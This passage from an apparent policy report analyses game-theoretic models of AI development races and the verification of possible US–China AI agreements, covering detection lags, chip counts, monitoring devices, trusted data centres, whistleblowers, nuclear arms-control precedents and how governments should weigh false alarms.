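When news about a rival arrives slowly, a company that keeps racing to check whether the rival has really stopped must accept a long period of danger, so it may prefer to stop at the agreed moment. Faster news shortens that period, so each company waits to see the other stop first, and neither stops. If news is faster still, a company can accept the risk of stopping first, because a rational rival will soon find out and follow. Early stopping then becomes possible again, but with one company leading instead of both acting together. It is also unreliable at this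 level of trust. With a delay of half a unit, the upper bound on the chance that two rational companies race forever is still about 90 per cent.

These results depend on the danger ending when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a risk that remains after development stops. In that case, a company cares only about how much further progress would add to the risk, so a danger that is severe but no longer growing gives it no reason to stop.

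### Progress that a rival can hide

Fudenberg and Koh returned to the problem in September 2026, after Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow its development of advanced AI. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a company can develop AI. Both companies are at risk of a disaster whenever the more advanced one is ahead of safety research, even during a pause. They can avoid the danger by pacing, which means developing AI only as fast as safety research advances.

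The outcome depends on the risk that racing creates. If that risk stays the same however far racing gets ahead of safety research, it is the chance of disaster per unit of time. If it varies, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable. With α and β defined as before, there are three regions.

| Risk from racing | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
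| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

Suppose α is 0.3 a year, β is 0.2 and g is 0.5. The two limits are then 5 and 15 per cent a year. If faster safety research raised g to 0.8, the limits would fall to 2 and 6 per cent, so the companies could sustain pacing at a lower level of risk. Pacing would also be more attractive because the companies could grow more quickly without danger.

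Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company can hide its progress until it deploys a new model. If L is the detection lag, a company that secretly races while its rival keeps to the agreed pace gains a lead of

L × (1 − g)

before the rival can respond. If g is 0.5, a 12-month lag gives it a lead equal to six months of progress at full speed, and a two-month lag gives it one month. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but it can't recover the lost ground if both then go at full speed.

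Whether the companies can sustain pacing depends on how this lead compares with the losses from the race that follows. The next table uses the same illustrative values, with future profits discounted at 15 per cent a year and a constant risk whenever AI is ahead of safety research.

| Risk of disaster each year | Longest detection lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 4 per cent | Pacing fails at any lag |
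| 5.5 per cent | 6 months |
| 6 per cent | 12 months |
| 10 per cent | Nearly 6 years |
| 15 per cent or more | Pacing survives at any lag |

At an annual risk of 5.5 per cent, a two-month lag would be short enough and a 12-month lag would be too long. But the longest acceptable lag is too sensitive to the risk for anyone to set a real inspection schedule from the table. If one expert put the risk at 5.5 per cent and another at 10 per cent, their longest acceptable lags would differ by a factor of more than 11.

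Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the AI testing organisation METR, follow their unreleased work. Their model assumes that the information is accurate once it arrives. In reality, a false alarm could also set off a race, because companies sustain pacing at intermediate risk by threatening to race forever if anyone stops pacing.

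### Why the results seem to conflict

Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know least, while *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* shows that companies can slow down more easily when they see each other's work sooner. These results are compatible because the players learn different things at different times.

| Model | What players learn | When they learn it | How they can respond | Effect of learning more |
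|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capability | Before a single choice | Only by choosing a safety level | Usually more dangerous |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capability | Before a single choice | Only by choosing a safety level | Safer, unless the race is highly decisive |
| Stafford and colleagues | Each other's technical knowledge | Throughout the race | By deploying or waiting | Not compared, but some known gaps are dangerous |
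| *Racing to Ruin* | That a rival has stopped | After a random delay | By stopping for good | Often safer, but sometimes worse when trust is limited |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Progress, and so effort | After a fixed lag | By changing speed at any time | Safer or no different |

When rivals learn each other's capabilities before making a single choice, they learn how much they could gain by cutting corners. They can't promise to be careful if the other is careful, because neither sees what the other did until the race is over. When rivals can watch each other and respond, information about effort works as a deterrent, because a company thinking of speeding up has to consider that its rival will do the same.

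*Racing to Ruin* falls between these cases. A company can respond only once to a rival's stop, and it can't restart if the rival turns out to have cheated. Trust therefore has a large effect, and a company may misuse faster information by waiting for its rival to stop first.

It is hard for a government to reveal its effort without also revealing its capabilities. It might show that a large group of chips was idle without showing how good its best model was. But in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, companies judge each other's effort by watching capability change, so each also learns exactly how close the other is. An arrangement for checking a slowdown could therefore make a race more intense if the slowdown collapsed.

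### From companies to states

Emery-Xu et al. and Stafford et al. modeled races between states. Fudenberg and Koh modeled companies, though both papers suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China. Some differences between companies and states make restraint look easier for states, and others make it look harder.

A company usually has to release a model to earn money from it, which limits how long it can hide its progress. An army can use a model without telling anyone. Its rival has to rely on satellites, informants and luck to detect the model, and neither side knows how long that will take. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also assumes that hidden models are harmless until a company deploys them. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face during a safety exercise showed that this assumption is doubtful for AI.

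The rewards also differ. The September model assumes that two companies that advance equally both become richer, so α is larger than β. Two armies that improve equally may gain nothing against each other, which would bring β close to α and the lower limit on risk close to zero. States could then sustain pacing at almost any level of risk. Racing would still be an equilibrium up to the same upper limit, so states would need some way to settle on pacing. States that want AI for economic growth as well as for war would be more like the companies in the model.

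But the September model has no finish line. A lead raises a company's profits, but its rival stays in business. A government that thought a six-month lead would let it disarm its rival would have little reason to fear the rival's response, and L × (1 − g) would understate the danger of a long lag. In that case, the earlier models, in which somebody wins and the race ends, may be a better guide.

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models also assume that the two players agree on the risk of disaster. If the American government put that risk at 3 per cent a year and the Chinese government put it at 20 per cent, the first would see racing as sensible and the second would see it as reckless. Learning more about each other's laboratories might not resolve the disagreement, because the two governments could interpret the same accident differently. Neither government is a single player, either. An American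 slowdown, for example, would also need the consent of competing companies.

### What open weights change

The race models have to be adapted to cover open weights, which can affect safety in opposite directions. In the formula s = Δ ÷ e, a rival that downloads a strong model reduces the leader's lead, Δ. With an enmity, e, of 0.8, a fall in the lead from 0.6 to 0.1 would cut the leader's safety level, s, from 0.75 to 0.125. But if publication also makes the race less zero-sum, as Loke and Casper argue, it may reduce enmity. Enmity would have to fall from 0.8 to about 0.13 to keep the safety level at 0.75. That seems unlikely for a model with serious military uses, though it might happen for one whose main value was commercial.

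Published models also let more teams compete. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with known capabilities, and with e and μ both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. Even if the United States and China both slowed down, a developer in a third country could overtake them and publish the result. Slowing down would then reduce the danger less, and each country would have less reason to do it.

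The loser of a race could also deploy a published model, perhaps with fewer precautions than the winner took. This resembles the extension in which both sides' precautions affect the risk, and it weakens each side's reason to be careful. Stopping would also mean less, because a state could restart from a published model better than any it had when it stopped. The limit on the race in *Racing to Ruin* depends on stopping being permanent, and Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that it no longer holds if companies can resume.

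Publication helps a rival see progress, but tests of the weights show little about how fast the developer is working now. If a laboratory publishes each model nine months after finishing it, a rival with no other source of information has a detection lag of at least nine months. With g at 0.5, the laboratory could use that time to gain a lead of four and a half months at full speed. A military programme that publishes nothing lacks even this limit, and the rival has to discover its progress some other way.

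## Gaining access without a full technical audit

A government that cannot see a rival's unpublished work from outside can ask for access. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to allow a full technical audit, but they could agree to something more limited, such as a list of data centres, a count of chips, or a device that records how heavily the chips are used. Each of these would give the other side some information about compliance, and probably about other things too.

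### Why states refuse inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why two rivals seldom negotiate the settlement that an arms race would eventually produce, even though doing so would save the cost of the weapons. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state with nothing to hide could let its rival look. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

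An agreement must therefore let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would do better by breaking the agreement and using what they found.

In the model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. If the watching state relies only on its own intelligence, a workable agreement exists only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k,

where τ is the chance of detecting a secret effort in any one period, λ is the chance that the effort produces the weapon in that period, and k is what the effort costs. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if the agreement simply collapsed, S is the total that the two states gain from the agreement, and δ is a discount on the future, slightly below 1. The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

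Suppose that S is 20, k is 2, λ is 10 per cent, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. If G is 100, the watching state needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the effort in each period, rising to two in three if G is 160. If G is above 220, no agreement works even if detection is certain.

A state whose satellites and spies gave it only a 20 per cent chance of detecting a violation would need its rival to grant it access. But that access would also improve the first state's prospects in a war, so it would demand better terms for keeping the agreement, leaving less to reward the rival with. If inspectors would learn enough of military value, no level of access would satisfy both states.

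Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq had nothing to hide but expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments never became confident that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, and their doubts contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count.

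### How AI compares with other technologies

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. It depends on how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the military and civilian versions look alike, and if the technology is widely used, they will also see a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement. The table shows where some of the paper's 24 technologies fall on these two measures.

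| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited access |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, at a tolerable risk | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Model weights seem to belong with cyber weapons, but *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large data centres somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. A large training site is easy to see, but it may mix civilian and military work. An inspector who saw enough to check one training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work. Harack and colleagues advise states to reduce this overlap by keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that they can admit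 inspectors later with less risk.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not technical calculations. The inspections would also have been opportunities to spy. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

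The value of an inspection depends on how well other evidence narrows the search. Suppose 70 tremors in a year looked suspicious, one was a nuclear test, and inspectors chose which to investigate at random. Three inspections would have about a 4 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 10 per cent chance. If better instruments cut the list to ten, the chances would rise to 30 and 70 per cent. The same reasoning applies to data centres, where a government needs to request fewer visits if it can monitor more from outside.

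Opponents of a complete ban also pointed out that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects similar disputes over any limit on training compute, and thinks they could escalate. A state that fears spying would restrict access, which would leave doubts about its compliance. Critics in the other country would then use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks, increasing the fear of spying.

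A 2026 book by Vaynman links arms control between adversaries to domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader. In Vaynman's account, this uncertainty leads rivals that had relied on informal understandings to hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while rivals that had expected deception take a calculated risk by agreeing to intensive inspections. Washington and Beijing fit both descriptions because they have informal understandings about AI and also suspect each other of bad faith.

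### Lists, counts and visits

A declaration is the least intrusive step. Each state could list its large data centres and chips, or give notice of large training runs. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any run above a set amount of compute, without a cap on its size. A declaration proves little by itself, but it gives the other side specific claims to check. If satellites or informants reveal a large site that is missing from the list, the omission is a breach regardless of what the site was doing. The drawback is that each state reveals the locations of some valuable targets.

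Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviewed 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to see which would suit AI. Krawec rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible because nobody needs a government's permission to build one. Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating because AI developers already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks but may not want to add more. Compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre rate low because no international body has the authority to collect them. This is less of an obstacle for two states, which can exchange lists directly, as Washington and Moscow did for their nuclear weapons.

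Inspectors could check a state's list of declared chips by visiting a data centre and looking for a random sample of them. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips but has moved 5,000 of them elsewhere. A sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If the site has moved only 1,000, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. If they found every chip in the sample, they could be confident that most of the declared chips were present that day, but they would not know what the chips were doing or whether the state had others.

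Between visits, cameras and shared control of the exits could show whether chips were leaving. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that chip registers and counts could be ready in less than a year, and joint monitoring of exits in less than two. New chips would be easier to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. But millions of older chips were already in use by then, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them.

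Chips could also report roughly where they are. A server at a known location sends a chip a signal and times the reply. If the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could use another computer to answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to four years to develop, and they doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough against a state.

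Inspectors could learn something about how a site uses its chips from how it connects them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. A group that can send out one megabyte a second could still run a model that answers questions, since that is enough for a couple of hundred thousand tokens of text a second. But to train a trillion-parameter model together, groups would have to exchange updates of perhaps two terabytes, each taking 23 days to send. Inspectors could check the cables and networking equipment without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need verification soon, though it could rule out work with images and video, and new training methods might need less communication between groups.

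### What people inside can reveal

Baker and colleagues organise verification into six layers and expect the three that rely on people to be ready soonest. Those three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and each state's own intelligence work. The other three rely on hardware: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

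The inspected state would consent to the proposed whistleblower programmes. Employees could privately read some of what their employer has declared and tell inspectors if it was false. Regular in-person meetings would make it harder for the state to silence employees. Inspectors and employees would discuss only a narrow set of agreed subjects, to protect other secrets. In interviews, inspectors would ask many employees similar questions and look for inconsistencies.

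Informants could expose almost any kind of violation, including a secret site or a hidden military project. But a lack of reports is weak evidence of compliance. Suppose 200 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 87 per cent. This falls to 18 per cent if only 20 people know, or if 200 people know but each is ten times less likely to report it. Even the huge Soviet germ weapons programme ran for well over a decade before an insider exposed it.

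Governments already use whistleblowers and interviews to enforce other rules. To use them for AI, the United States and China would both have to exempt these disclosures from their secrecy laws, and employees would have to believe the exemption would last.

### Devices that record how chips are used

A feature called secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which could then keep a signed log of what the chip runs. Baker and colleagues think this would give the clearest view of what chips do, but they doubt that current chips could withstand tampering by a state. They cite an Intel report that counts 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in security features of this kind from Intel and its competitor AMD. Engineers usually cannot repair such hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government would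 also have to trust chips that its rival's companies may have designed or made.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can add them to existing chips and both governments can examine them before they are installed. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a sensor measures the chips' power use or temperature. Analysts then compare the readings with the work the operator has declared. If the chips draw more power than that work should need, the operator may have left some work out of its declaration.

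This method leaves a margin of error. A site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours to account for over 90 days. If analysts can account for use only to within 5 per cent, about 1.1 million chip-hours could go unexplained. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40 per cent utilisation, that amounts to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too little to train a leading model from scratch but would exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

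Estimates of how soon such devices could be ready vary. Harack and colleagues write that some might take only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, but that nobody yet knows the cost and time of monitoring networks on a large scale. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof box, and another year to mass-produce it and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues warn that precise monitoring might require a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

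A monitoring device could also be used to spy. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published design, and that the inspected state take apart a random sample of the devices. Daley adds a requirement called filterability: the inspected state must be able to check what the device collected, what the other side kept and what it passed on. According to Daley, recent research has shown how to measure and reduce information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but not in a whole system with a hostile state on the other side. The rival could also store harmless-looking records and analyse them again years later with better AI.

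### A data centre that both sides trust

Harack and colleagues propose a way to check a state's models and training records without handing them over. The two governments would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. A check would then take four steps:

1. While the inspected state's chips work, either the chips themselves or equipment on their network calculates hashes of the code, weights and other data.
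2. The state gives these hashes, but not the data, to its rival.
3. Later, the state sends the encrypted data to the neutral data centre, where computers recalculate the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered it.
4. The computers run the rival's tests on the data and release only the results, such as "complies" or "does not comply".

The tests could, for example, measure a model's hacking skill or repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run to check whether they reproduce the declared results. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might fake records of training that never took place, so inspectors would need further tests to detect fake records.

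A yes-or-no answer reveals very little. A thousand of them contain 125 bytes of information, whereas a trillion-parameter model takes up at least a terabyte in common formats. The larger danger is that each state would bring some of its most valuable secrets into a building that its rival helps run. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of this information to that of nuclear weapon locations. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected state control the exits and block radio signals, while its rival supplies and protects the computers.

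Parts of this scheme already exist. Confidential computing lets a chip process encrypted data without revealing it to the chip's operator. Some leading AI chips offer it, and Huawei is among the companies that have built or announced a version. The UK's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the software organisation OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. The pilot shows that the method can work between willing partners, but protecting data from a hostile intelligence service with physical access to the chips would be far harder.

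Harack and colleagues forecast that data-centre rules could become verifiable within a few years, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed, for example, that AI methods would improve quickly and that a treaty might have to cover the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. For military sites, they suggested researching data centres in containers, which inspectors could approve before the army moved them to undisclosed locations.

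They are less pessimistic about politics, since the scheme depends on governments wanting it to succeed. Scher and Thiergart state the same assumption openly. They imagine a worldwide response as strong as the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and cheats who would spend billions of dollars to avoid detection. Talks between the United States and China have so far shown no sign of political will on that scale.

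Several of these checks together should be stronger than one. If three checks each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch it 87.5 per cent of the time. But if whatever defeated one check also defeated the others, the chance would stay at 50 per cent. For example, moving the work to a secret site with no recording devices would defeat every check that relies on them.

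### What nuclear inspections achieved

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reviews treaties on nuclear non-proliferation, limits on American and Soviet or Russian nuclear weapons, and nuclear test bans. The strongest verification system for each kind of treaty has had no known major failure. That record is encouraging but not conclusive, because there were few known attempts at serious cheating and other violations may have gone undetected.

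IAEA inspections failed in Iraq because inspectors concentrated on the sites that Iraq had declared, while it came close to building a nuclear weapon elsewhere. Governments then gave the agency more power to look for undeclared sites. An AI agreement that counted chips only in declared data centres would make the same mistake.

The nuclear record also shows that states will accept a good deal of exposure. Nearly all of them have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. States usually started with something less sensitive. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and IAEA inspectors checked research reactors before whole national programmes. This history supports starting an AI agreement with a few data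 centres and agreeing in advance how to expand it.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues compared 31 arms control agreements from an Uppsala University database. They scored each from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of checks, how deep inspections could go, and whether they were automatic. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.69, and its successor New START scored 56.84. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, even though germ weapons are extremely dangerous. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored, on average, only about 14 points higher than those on low-risk ones.

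Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union could both demand strict checks because they had equally strong reasons to want them. Wan and colleagues expect reporting requirements for AI to be much easier to introduce than deep access to models and training data. They produced the comparison at a two-day research event in April 2026 and chose the weight of each feature themselves, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact scores.

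AI differs from nuclear weapons in some important ways. Uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and give off radiation, which helps inspectors track them. Making enough of the right kind is also the hardest step in building a bomb, so a state without the material has little use for a design. With open weights, the most expensive step in building the AI is already done, and anyone can copy the result. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons, while a state that hopes for a lasting monopoly on the best AI has no such reason for restraint.

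### The case against negotiating limits

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that Washington should not negotiate limits on AI. They expect that American law would hold American companies to an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. They also argue that a slowdown would help China catch up, and that there is nothing to inspect because the same model can write both legal briefs and phishing emails. They would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools and skilled people, an advantage they think could last five to ten years. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section containing the argument about inspection.

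That argument is persuasive for software and its uses but less so for large-scale training. Dodge and Hochberg say that nobody can inspect chip-hours, but they don't consider devices that might count them. The export controls they prefer also depend on knowing where chips go. They describe a fraud case in Singapore over where servers with restricted chips were going, and report that at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. They take these leaks as proof that nobody could enforce an agreement, but the same leaks weaken export controls. Inspectors who could count chips in China would make smuggling easier to detect.

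Dodge and Hochberg also call the Soviet record of complying with arms control extremely poor, while the nuclear review reports a widely held view that both superpowers mostly kept to their nuclear limits. Much of the difference may come from which treaties are counted. The worst Soviet violation was of the germ weapons ban, which had no inspectors.

Their point about the leading state's interests is harder to answer. Daley accepts that a state that expects a lasting and decisive lead would have little incentive to accept monitoring. An agreement to give notice of large training runs would restrict the leader less than a cap, since both countries could keep developing AI. But even that agreement would probably appeal to Washington only if it doubted that its lead would last.

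*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the American think tank R Street a week before a meeting between Trump and Xi, supports talks but opposes binding limits. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships by tonnage. When Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build without limits, the other countries had already planned their navies around the treaty. The paper also cites the secret Soviet germ weapons programme. It says AI has no equivalent of tonnage, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do.

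Japan left the naval treaty openly, and no inspectors had a right to enter Soviet laboratories, so neither example shows that inspections fail. The naval case is a better argument for planning how to respond if a partner leaves. The lack of a good unit of measurement is a serious problem, though. Chip-hours are perhaps the nearest equivalent to tonnage, but developers can do more with each one every year.

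### Weights that are already public

Most of these mechanisms cannot show whether an army is using a model that anyone can download.

| Mechanism | Would it reveal an army's use of public weights? |
|---|---|
| Declarations | Only if the army reports it |
| Chip registers, counts and location checks | No, they show where chips are and not what they run |
| Slow links between groups of chips | No, the chips can still run models |
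| Recording devices | Only on chips that have them, and only if the work is large enough to notice |
| Trusted data centre | Only for work that the army submits |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes, if someone who knows about it talks |

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. An army that runs Mistral Large 4 on a single eight-chip server uses far less computing power than that. Retraining the model also takes little compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, retraining its 52 billion active parameters on a billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or some 220 chip-hours at the speed assumed above. The unexplained 5 per cent at the 10,000-chip site could hide almost 5,000 such jobs.

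Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a government can monitor every use of a model only if it knows where every copy is. They suggest keeping the weights inside a closely watched data centre, which is possible only for models that nobody has published or stolen.

Governments could try to monitor smaller groups of chips, but the monitoring would soon extend to ordinary offices and homes. Harack and colleagues note that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Exempting weaker hardware would make an agreement much easier to carry out, but it would leave a significant share of AI work outside the rules.

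Informants are the main exception in the table, but a smaller project also has fewer potential informants. If 20 people adapted a public model for an army, and each had a 1 per cent chance of revealing the project in any year, it would have about an even chance of staying secret for three and a half years.

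## Judging compliance and choosing a response

Once a government has gathered evidence, it has to decide whether its rival is complying and what to do if it seems not to be. The Congressional Research Service (1982), which advises the US Congress, distinguishes monitoring, which means collecting data, from verification, which means assessing the data and deciding how much they matter and how to respond. Satellites, chip counts and informants are only means of monitoring, so officials still have to decide how much cheating to tolerate.

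### How much verification is enough

President Nixon asked his negotiators for a missile agreement that was "adequately verifiable". According to *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all used roughly the same test. Verification was adequate if American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk in time for the United States to respond effectively, even if smaller breaches might go unnoticed.

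Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told the Senate in 1979 that this test put the Soviet Union in a "double bind", because cheating small enough to stay hidden would not be worth the political risk, and cheating large enough to matter would be discovered in time. When a senator suggested that Mrs Brown would be suspicious if her husband told her he had been "adequately faithful", Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. The same applies to treaties, since an imperfectly verified agreement may still be safer than none.

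The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective" as the standard for verification. Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, wanted checks that would detect threats in time and also make ambiguous situations less likely. But the definition of "effective" that Nitze gave in Senate hearings on the INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, was much the same as the old test for "adequate". *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) records that in 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should reveal patterns of small violations. A rival might use small breaches to test whether anyone will object.

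Some critics wanted proof that the Soviet Union was not cheating at all. One of them, Amrom Katz, warned, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The same would be true of any country, whether or not it had cheated. No amount of evidence can prove that a country is not cheating at all, so SIPRI concludes that timely detection of militarily significant violations is the only workable standard.

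Governments still have to decide which violations are significant. One proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives would have treated verification as adequate if it could detect secret production equal to 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. A rival could then have hidden about 1 per cent a year, which would hardly affect the balance between two huge arsenals but would be enough for 1,000 bombs. Brown expected that a president who defended such a standard would make the front page of the New York Times.

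Brown's double bind probably works for a cap on very large training runs, because a run big enough to matter needs thousands of chips. It fails for an army that adapts a published model to choose targets, since the project could be both important and small enough to hide. It also assumes that a small breach brings only a small advantage, which is wrong if an early lead in AI grows by itself.

### Detection in time

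Suppose, for illustration, that a government has three independent ways to detect a violation, with a 30, 40 and 50 per cent chance of success in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.79, or 79 per cent.

If discovery is equally likely at any time, violations would stay secret for an average of 1 ÷ −ln(0.21) years, or about 7.7 months. About 4 per cent would still be secret after two years.

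Whether 79 per cent is adequate depends on how quickly a violation produces a military advantage. If a secret project takes 18 months to produce one and the other side needs six months to respond, that side has to discover the project within a year, and its chance of doing so is 79 per cent. If the project takes 12 months, the other side has to discover it within six, and the chance falls to 54 per cent. If it takes six months or less, as it may well for an army that starts from a published model, even quick detection comes too late.

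The calculation also assumes that nothing defeats all three methods at once. Suppose half of all cheats would use an undeclared site that every method misses. The yearly chance of detection would fall to 39.5 per cent. Waiting would also help much less than before, raising the chance to only about 50 per cent after five years, because the methods would never detect the cheats using such sites. If every cheat used one, the chance would be zero.

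A lower chance of detection also weakens deterrence. If a cheat gains 1 unit by escaping detection, a 79 per cent chance of being caught makes cheating unprofitable on average when the loss from being caught is about 0.27 units, but at a 39.5 per cent chance the loss has to be about 1.5 units.

The other side must also be able to act on what it finds. *Verification and the New START Treaty*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, describes the worst case as an agreement that is hard to verify, restricts the United States and leaves it little power to deny a violator the benefits. Officials might then neglect other defences because they believed the agreement was working. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advises a government that can't verify an agreement effectively to say so, and to pursue it anyway if it is in the national interest. That would be sensible advice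 for the Shenzhen pledge on human control.

### When the alarm is false

Monitoring also raises alarms about states that are complying. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of violating an agreement in a given year. The three methods together raise an alarm in 79 per cent of years with a violation and in 10 per cent of years without one. Over 1,000 years, they would produce about 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm reflected a real violation would be only about 29 per cent.

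The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. An official who thought there was a 50 per cent chance of cheating would raise it to 89 per cent after the same alarm. Officials should therefore write down their estimates before any alarm.

In 1987 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation of a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. American analysts estimated the size of each explosion from its tremor, correcting for geological differences between the American and Soviet test sites. Six agencies had split three to three over the evidence, and Reagan broke the tie. Hafemeister, then a technical adviser at the State Department, writes that the correction was much too small, which made the Soviet tests look larger than they were. Measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 helped settle the matter, and President George H. W. Bush dropped the charge in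 1990. Hafemeister believes politics influenced the accusation, because it relieved pressure on the United States to accept a complete test ban.

A second check should therefore come before any punishment. If it is as accurate as the first and independent of it, a second alarm raises the chance of a real breach from 29 to 77 per cent, and no alarm lowers it to 9 per cent. Independence is essential because another agency that studied the same tremors with the same geological correction would have repeated the mistake. Measurements at the test site could expose it.

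After the first alarm, there is still a 71 per cent chance that the rival is complying, just above the two-thirds needed to make restraint worthwhile in the assurance game. A government that punished every first alarm would usually be punishing an honest rival and giving it a reason to arm. But a cheat would keep working while an alarm was being checked, so the two sides should agree on a quick procedure for checking alarms before one occurs.

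### From a private question to withdrawal

How sure a government should be of a violation before it acts depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If wrongly leaving an agreement is four times as bad as wrongly staying in, the government should leave only if it is at least 80 per cent sure of a violation. In this example, even two alarms are not quite enough to justify leaving. One alarm is easily enough to justify a private question, because asking does so little harm.

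**A private query** needs only a specific observation that the rival might be able to explain. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union sometimes moved missiles on their launchers when it should have moved them separately. It changed the practice after discussions in a joint commission. In March 1990 it blocked American inspectors for ten days from X-raying missiles as they left a factory, because it objected to the inspectors' procedures. It allowed the X-rays again once the procedures had changed. A query is unlikely to start a race, but it can show a cheating rival which activity to hide. Too many baseless queries could also convince an honest rival that the other side is using the agreement to spy.

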